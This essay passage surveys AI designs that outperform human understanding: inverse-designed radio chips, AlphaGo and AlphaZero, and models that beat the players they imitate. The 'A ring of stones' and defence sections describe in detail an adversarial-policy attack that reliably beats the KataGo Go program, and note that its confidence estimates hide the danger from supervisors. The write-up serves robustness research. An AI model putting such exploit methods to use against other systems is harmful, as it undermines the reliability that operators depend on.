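The antennas looked as strange as Thompson's circuit, but their behavior was much easier to predict. A bent-wire antenna obeys well-known equations, so an engineer can calculate what a different bend would do, even if there is no simple explanation for why this particular shape is good. Being able to predict the effect of a change is half of understanding a design. Engineers could not reliably do this for Thompson's circuit because the simulation failed.

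### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Engineers now use similar searches to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. These chips contain metal patterns that split, filter and combine signals. An engineer usually starts from a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjusts its dimensions. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the electrical behaviour and a computer searches for a pattern that produces it.

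Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published a prominent example in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. Calculating how a pattern will behave takes a long time, so the group trained neural networks to predict a pattern's behaviour from a picture of it. According to a news summary, *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, the pictures ranged from 10 by 10 to 25 by 25 pixels, and each pixel had two possible values. The largest size allows 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸, patterns. The program generated 4,000 patterns at random, selected those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, altered them randomly to make 4,000 more, and repeated these steps.

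The clearest gain was in speed. The method designed a structure 300 micrometres square in about six minutes, compared with 21 days for the older approach. The group had some of the designs manufactured, and these performed much as the networks had predicted. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an earlier amplifier from the group that covered frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Across that range, its maximum output varied between 47 and 89 milliwatts, and it turned 16% to 24.7% of the power supplied into added signal. Sengupta's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises Sengupta's own article.

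Sengupta told The Engineer, in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". His co-author Uday Khankhoje said that the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". Both remarks are about why a pattern works. As with the antenna, the designers know where the metal is and can calculate the effect of moving it. They lack a short explanation that would let them draw the next good pattern by hand.

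The strongest follow-up so far uses no neural network. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design patterns on up to seven layers of metal, as Gruet (2026) reported in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and Chenna calculated that producing enough examples to train a network would take decades. Their program instead starts with a simple shape, adds or removes a pixel of metal, and runs a full simulation. It keeps the change if the circuit improves and reverses it otherwise.

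A commercial factory made the chips by its standard process. The conference abstract *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that amplifiers of this kind reached a peak efficiency of over 30% on less than 0.08 square millimetres. Design time fell from six to twelve months to two weeks or less. Chenna told Gruet that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, said he could not explain why the program's designs were better than his own. This is his expert judgement, and Gruet's article, published by the university, includes no measured comparison with one of Hashemi's chips.

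Many designs fail before anyone manufactures them. SciTechDaily reported from Princeton that the AI also produces faulty arrangements, which people have to correct. Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen in *K-TRAIL*. They trained a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, on about 85,000 layouts and asked it for layouts with a given electrical response. Many of its designs looked sensible, but some contained disconnected pieces of metal, and in the worst cases the error was as large as the requested response. Adding a single pixel of metal to one layout substantially changed its response.

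Such sensitivity is a problem for any search that relies on a network's predictions. If 4,000 designs are equally good but the network's errors differ from one to the next, the search will pick the design that the network overrates most. Wiener described a machine that wins only on points, and here the points come from a prediction. Saha and colleagues reduced the errors by running a proper simulator on 64 candidates at intervals while the model was still generating them. They have not yet had any of the designs manufactured, and they used the same simulator with the same settings to guide the search and to judge the results. If the simulator models some physical effect incorrectly, the error will affect both steps.

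### When testing can stand in for understanding

Two designs that behave identically in every test get the same score, no matter how differently they behave elsewhere. If every test takes place near 31°C, a tone circuit that fails at 43°C can therefore score as well as one that works there, and the search may end up with either. The fragile circuit is the more likely result if fragile designs are more common, are easier to reach by small steps, or exploit something that happens to be constant during the tests.

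The obvious remedy is to test each circuit under more varied conditions. Thompson planned to score each one on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, so that circuits could no longer rely on the peculiarities of one chip. He warned that success was not certain, because nobody could test every combination. Chip designers still face this problem. *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026) notes that most AI methods for power amplifiers either design for a single set of conditions or need computationally intensive simulations of many. Its method models variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature.

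Tests that resemble actual use can replace a good deal of understanding. If a device fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is about 5%, so 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But this conclusion holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so 300 passes at 31°C are no evidence that the device works at 43°C.

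Engineers also cannot learn from the tests themselves which conditions to include. Thompson and NASA's engineers knew more about the designs' surroundings than about the designs themselves. Thompson tried different temperatures because he knew that silicon's electrical properties change with heat, and NASA's engineers knew that a lower orbit would change what an antenna had to do.

Testing a circuit over long periods is harder than testing it across temperatures. A circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour because of its own internal dynamics. A search that spends five seconds on each candidate would never detect this. Thompson and Layzell could largely rule it out for the tone circuit, although they did not know how the circuit measured time. They had shown that every high pulse returned the feedback loops to the same settled state, so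 a fault had little opportunity to build up from one wave to the next. They learned more about the circuit's long-term behaviour from this partial explanation of the feedback loops than they would have from a longer test.

For circuits that are too hard to analyze this way, they also suggested adding a simpler surrounding mechanism that engineers do understand, which detects a failure and resets the circuit to a safe state. This restores some control without explaining the design, if someone knows what a failure looks like and the reset comes soon enough to help.

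## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

A program that learns a game by playing itself trains only against opponents it creates. Samuel's checkers program learned partly this way and reached amateur strength. In the 2010s, the same idea produced Go programs that defeated the world's best players. People then found that they could beat several of these programs with a trick that a beginner can learn to avoid.

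In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that the game was hard for computers because it has so many lines of play and its positions are difficult to judge. Their program, AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, used one neural network to select moves and another to judge positions.

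### How the programs learn

The method is easiest to follow in AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a single network that takes in a position and outputs a proposal, p, which gives a probability for every possible move, and an estimate, v, of who is winning. The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless.

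The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, 1,600 of them for each move in the training games. Each exploration starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest total of Q + U until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. Q is the average of the estimates found so far beyond that move, and U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried:

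U = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search tries A first, but if the positions after A look bad, A's average drops and the search turns to B. It might end with 300 visits to A, 1,100 to B and 200 to all other moves. B's share of the visits is then 69% and A's is 19%. These shares are usually a much better guide than the original proposal, so the program trains the network to reproduce them. Apart from a small penalty on large settings, training reduces the quantity

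(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π is each move's share of the visits. The first term is small when the estimate matches the result, and the second is smallest when the proposal matches the visit shares. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves because they start from better proposals. Samuel had also relied on scores being more trustworthy after look-ahead, but he had to supply the features of the board himself.

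Even after training, AlphaGo Zero relied on search for much of its strength. Its final network was rated 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest without searching and 5,185 when it searched, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015.

### What people supplied

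The versions differed most in how much they took from human players.

| Version | Human knowledge it used | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee (2015–16) | Rules, expert games, hand-made board features | Beat Fan Hui; beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Rules, expert games at the start of training, hand-made board features | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
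| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, including the symmetry of the board | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training; beat Master 89–11 after 40 days |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) | Beat leading programs in all three games |

The DeepMind team alone made AlphaGo Zero, whereas AlphaGo Lee's makers also included the players whose games it had learned from. Besides supplying the rules, the team chose a network designed for images, which suits a square grid, and tuned the search settings. Training then ran without human intervention, and the three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

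To test what human games contributed, the team trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiment supports that claim when the comparison is with pure imitation. Starting from human games constrains a program much less, since AlphaGo Master did so and still won all 60 of its games against professionals.

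AlphaZero used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been far better at picking out the lines worth examining. Although the learning method was general, the team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

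AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to learn some things that people find easy. A ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things a human beginner learns. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only much later in its training.

### Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised Lee Sedol and the commentators. It put a stone on the fifth line, further from the edge than convention recommended. Lee had to answer it before anyone could explain why it was good, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee later said he had wondered whether the moves he knew were the right ones, and that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more".

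*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and people lack. That was a fair description on the day of the match, but players have since had years to study the move, with strong programs on which they can try out the alternatives. It is now best described as a move that people came to understand later. The delay mattered to Lee because he needed the explanation during the game. But one famous move is weak evidence of how much people can learn from such programs in general, and better evidence exists.

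### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find chess ideas inside AlphaZero that people did not already have, and then to teach those ideas to four grandmasters who were current or former world champions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

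When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the preferred and the rejected line. Many directions can satisfy this, so they took one that used as few of the numbers as possible. The result is something that the preferred plan has more of than the alternatives do, though nobody yet knows what it means in chess terms.

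They then kept only the concepts that could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in the relevant positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they kept only those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human ones, which removed another 27.1%.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the first puzzles and 47% of the new ones. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

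One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A player who knows this understands AlphaZero's move, because they can say why it works and what would change if the pawn were elsewhere.

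The concept behind the move is less clear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and their own description of it is vague. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to find certain moves without being able to state the idea that connects them. They may also have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players this strong are less prone to it. The study cannot rule it out because all four players had the same kind of lesson. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would help settle the question.

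Other evidence suggests that stronger play may be harder to describe in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. Familiar concepts therefore fit the deeper layers poorly. People might still be able to learn the unfamiliar ones, and the grandmasters' scores are modest evidence that they can learn some.

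### How professional Go changed

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a strong open-source program that also learns by self-play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) had explained that the program used for such comparisons must be stronger than the players, because a program only as good as they are could not identify moves better than its own.

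The quality of professional play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the change, moves that departed from known sequences scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap fell to about 0.09.

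Some of this improvement could have come from professionals memorising the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Professionals also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be useless.

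These tests make it likely that professionals learned something they could apply in new positions. The programs may not have caused the whole improvement, because the study compares different periods and other things may also have changed between them. The study also doesn't show that people have caught up with the program, because it measured how far professionals moved towards the program's standard, and only in the first 60 moves of each game.

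### A ring of stones

KataGo, the judge in that study, has a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker needed to run that network but did not need access to its internal settings.

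The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and the researchers stopped it completely by restricting when KataGo could pass. A new attacker trained against the protected version then found a much more damaging method.

The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then fills in the points next to the ring until it can capture the whole group. KataGo could often have saved the ring but doesn't respond in time. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

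The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes it much stronger than any person. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it explored ten million continuations per move, which would take a high-end home computer more than an hour. The search uses KataGo's network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can miss the danger whenever the network does.

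Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker did not become a good Go player, and it loses to human amateurs.

Humans can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Other people have used the method to beat several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

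Researchers can say when KataGo will fail but can only partly explain why. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one where a single stone broke the ring. The network's activity was similar for both positions until its 26th layer, where a few components differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same components. These findings narrow down where the error arises but don't explain which calculation goes wrong.

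KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the cause may be the type of network. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. It may have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that rule may fail on groups as large as these rings. Self-play could leave such an error in place for a long time, because few games will expose it if neither side tends to build and attack rings. Similarly, Thompson's tests near 31°C could not penalise a circuit that failed at 43°C.

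The weakness probably has little effect on the measurements of professional play, because they cover only the first 60 moves, and a ring that decides a game usually takes longer to build and surround.

### Three attempts at a defence

The KataGo team responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat the new networks reliably. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against one of the new networks, using a slightly different ring.

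Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after the KataGo team had given the networks much more of the same training. One newly trained attacker built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker used no ring and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, though with KataGo searching less deeply. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from recapturing.

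The researchers also spent nine rounds training a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the improved defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it at a very deep search setting. A new attacker that had not taken part in these rounds won 81% of games at a moderate setting, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender. It won only 4% when the defender searched more deeply, so the defender's training gave some protection. To a human player, the rings in these attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle. The defenders had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what the rings had in common.

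The third defence tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker with some additional training still beat it in 78% of games, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likeliest remaining explanation, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They did not test this directly, but they suggest training against more varied opponents as a possible remedy.

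All of these figures are for networks from 2024 or earlier. They show that three reasonable defences failed, though each made attacks harder. A secure Go program may still be possible, and it remained easy to defend against any attack that did not change.

### What "superhuman at Go" means

A program's rating summarises its results against the opponents it has faced. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 2.7% against opponents who use the ring attack. If one opponent in 10,000 uses the attack, KataGo's overall win rate falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, even though anyone who knows the trick can beat it almost every time.

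A single rating also assumes that players can be ranked by strength. KataGo beats amateurs, the attacker beats KataGo, and the same amateurs beat the attacker, so no ranking can fit all three results. "Superhuman" accurately describes the program's average results in ordinary play, but it does not imply that the program is better than people in every position or against every opponent.

Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed separate criteria for a secure Go program. One is that nobody can induce it to make a losing blunder a person would avoid, and another is that training an attacker to beat it takes a great deal of computing power. None of their defended programs met the first. Someone supervising KataGo's play by its own estimate of its chance of winning would also get little warning, since that estimate often stays above 99% until it is too late to save the ring. A novice who had been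 told about the trick could see the danger much earlier by looking at the board.

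## Models that play better than the people they imitate

AlphaGo Zero could exceed human players because it learned from the results of its own games. A model trained only to predict what people do has no such source of correction. Training pushes it to match what people played or wrote, including their mistakes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, states the usual expectation that such a learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert".

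Some chess models trained only on amateurs' games play better than any of those amateurs. The relevant makers here are the people who supplied the games.

### Why copying is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the claim a precise form. Suppose k experts produce the training data, where an "expert" is anyone the model learns from, however weak. Every move or answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test positions. The model f̂ transcends its sources if

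R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

In words, its average reward is higher than that of the best single expert. Unlike Wiener's "transcend", the definition concerns performance alone.

A perfect imitator cannot meet this definition if every expert contributes equally to every kind of position. The imitator reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

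An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. More data does not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

But a model's predictions do not have to be used in the way they were learned. For each position the model gives every possible move a probability. It can pick a move at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or it can always play the most probable one. Suppose three players each find the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise play a bad move, a different one for each player. The average of the three looks like this:

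| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bad move A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bad move B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bad move C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that samples from the average of the players' probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do, while a model that takes the most probable move finds it every time. If all three players instead favour the same bad move, its average probability is 0.6, and the model that takes the most probable move always plays it, which is worse than any of the players.

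A setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts the program between these two ways of choosing. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the program squares them before rescaling, which raises the probability of the best move in the table from 40% to 57%. At τ = 0.25 that probability is 84%. As τ approaches zero, the program almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always taking the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

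Low temperature has been described as a majority vote among the experts. The comparison is useful but needs care, because each player in the table prefers a bad move. If each cast one vote for a favourite, the best move would get none. The model in effect picks the move the players make most often in total over many games, which is the best move. For the same reason, the method also works with one player. If that player knows the best move but plays at random three times in ten, a model of them at low temperature will leave out the random moves.

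### Better chess from weaker players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on games from the public server Lichess. The server's records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. The researchers capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves. The researchers did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

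The team rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three fixed strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 95%, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. It exceeded 1000 only at low temperatures. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating at any setting.

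The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, by Stockfish's estimate. In some positions the gain was over five points. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one serious blunder. If different players make different blunders, each blunder has a low probability in the average of their play, and a low temperature removes it.

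Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes them. To check, they looked at positions that came up more than 100 times and found that the players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose, as their explanation predicts. They also built an artificial task in which five simulated experts each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort data into ten classes. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

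The chess evidence for this explanation is thin, though. It consists of three sets of games, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size that is never given the board position may reach its limit near 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Training a larger network on the same three sets would help to distinguish the two explanations. The basic result does not depend on which is right.

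The result is also modest as an example of exceeding human understanding. The model improves on its sources by dropping their errors and keeping moves they already played fairly often, so a stronger player could explain most of those moves immediately. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

At one temperature, the network plays no better than the people it imitates, and at another it plays much better, without further training. A tester who tried only τ = 1 would therefore underestimate it.

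### Errors that cancel, specialists and combinations

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes by which a model can outperform the people it imitates, one of which is removing errors. To study each route separately, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. All the names were fictional, so the facts could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and then had it complete facts.

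The first route, cancelling errors, works as it does in chess. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on 100 of these experts. When set to give its most probable answer, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly, because about 20 experts agreed on the truth for a typical fact while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of τ = 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

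People's errors are rarely so independent, because those who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do well by a second route, selecting the right specialist, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each wrote 90% of the text about their own field, a model that samples from what it has read scores 90%. If they wrote equal amounts about both fields, it scores 50%.

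Plain imitation is enough here, which seems to contradict the earlier proof. That proof assumed that every expert contributes equally to every kind of question, and specialists do not. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues showed that such a model can beat both only if the average over the test questions of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

is greater than zero. Here r is the reward an expert earns on a question and g is the probability that a text on that question came from that expert. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who wrote about it.

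The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. A setting, α, controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With α = 1, an expert who was right about 90% of an area wrote down 90% of the facts that came up in it, and one who was right about 10% wrote down 10%. With α = 0.8, those figures rose to 92% and 28%. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it became almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Some of this success may be due to errors cancelling out, because the false beliefs again seem to have been random replacements rather than misconceptions that many experts shared.

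Developers can also estimate who the specialists are. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method for language models that learns each annotator's reliability only from a record of who gave which label. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and gives more weight to annotators who seem to guess less. If a group of annotators all made the same mistake, their errors would not be random, and the method could easily treat their agreement as a sign of skill.

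The third route, combining knowledge, is harder. Suppose one specialist knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, but nobody knows both facts. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model, with a billion parameters, which award the film's writer had won. The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly and had also been trained on 80,000 two-step questions that a single specialist could answer. On questions that needed two specialists, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the writer's name, it got over 60% right. This step splits the question into two simpler ones, each of which some specialist could answer.

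Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and look up two in a row. A learner that prefers the simplest solution should switch to the second method once it has seen more two-step examples than there are single facts, with some allowance for the added complexity of combining them. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless that added complexity is large, an ideal learner would have switched and answered nearly everything correctly. The model scored 34%, which suggests that real training favours simple solutions much less strongly than the theory assumes.

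### Getting more out of language models

Language models show a similar gap between what they usually write and their most probable answers. Finding the most probable answer is harder for them than for a chess model, because an answer consists of hundreds of words or parts of words chosen one after another. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a problem begin with "First" and 40% with "Let". The "First" answers split evenly between two versions, while the "Let" answers are all identical. Choosing the most probable opening, "First", then leads to an answer with a probability of 30%, even though the answer that begins with "Let" has a probability of 40%.

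Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to favour probable complete answers. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the new version if the model finds the whole more probable. They compared this with ordinary sampling, with low temperature applied one step at a time, and with reinforcement learning, in which further training rewards the model for correct answers. For a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, called Qwen2.5-Math, the percentages of correct answers were:

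| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Favouring probable whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without further training, the model nearly matched its reinforcement-trained version in mathematics and science and did better in programming, but it had to generate about nine times as much text. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method that runs more than ten times faster, and argues that much of the reasoning ability usually credited to reinforcement learning was already latent in the original model.

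*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions the explanation for the gains, but not the gains themselves. The paper found that the programs do not come close to sampling from the intended distribution of answers. A much simpler method, which starts many answers and at intervals keeps only the most probable ones, recovered most of the improvement. Models trained to match the intended distribution closely beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only if they were already fairly good at the task. We would expect this from the three players, since concentrating on probable answers helps only where those answers tend to be right.

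These experiments show how much a model's score can depend on how it chooses its answers. They do not establish transcendence in the formal sense, because none of them compares a model with the people who wrote its training text.

Repeated attempts do not fix errors that the attempts share. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) studied systems that answer a question many times and return one of the answers. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but the vote between answers settles within a few dozen attempts. If the leading answer is wrong by then, further attempts only make the system more confident in it.

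Combining different models can work less well than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), mixed groups of models that discussed their estimates also did worse than groups of copies of the best model.

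These results count against simple votes and open discussion, but other ways of combining answers may still work. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found benefits from learned weights that account for which models tend to err together. That information isn't available from any single model, so the gain does not come just from finding the best model and using its answers.

### What the contributors could do together

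The definition of transcendence compares a model with the best individual in its data, not with the group. If the three players kept a joint record of their moves and played whichever was most frequent, they would find the best move every time, as the model does. Specialists can likewise pass a question to the right colleague, and a lawyer and a cryptographer can work together on a problem that neither could solve alone.

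Chess gives some idea of what large groups can do. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a single game against anyone on Chess.com who wanted to join. The pieces started in a shuffled order, and his opponents chose each move by vote. According to Michigan Public (2025), some 143,000 people took part over six and a half weeks, and the game ended in a draw. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reported that they had five coaches, including a grandmaster, and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments.

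The group came close to losing early on. At move five, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Thousands of people can make the same tempting mistake, and a plain count of votes offers no protection if they slightly outnumber those who choose the sound move. One of the coaches said the team later became more organised and began to watch for moves that might lose the game. Earlier crowds did less well. According to LatestLY, Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 opponents in 1999 and Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 in 2024.

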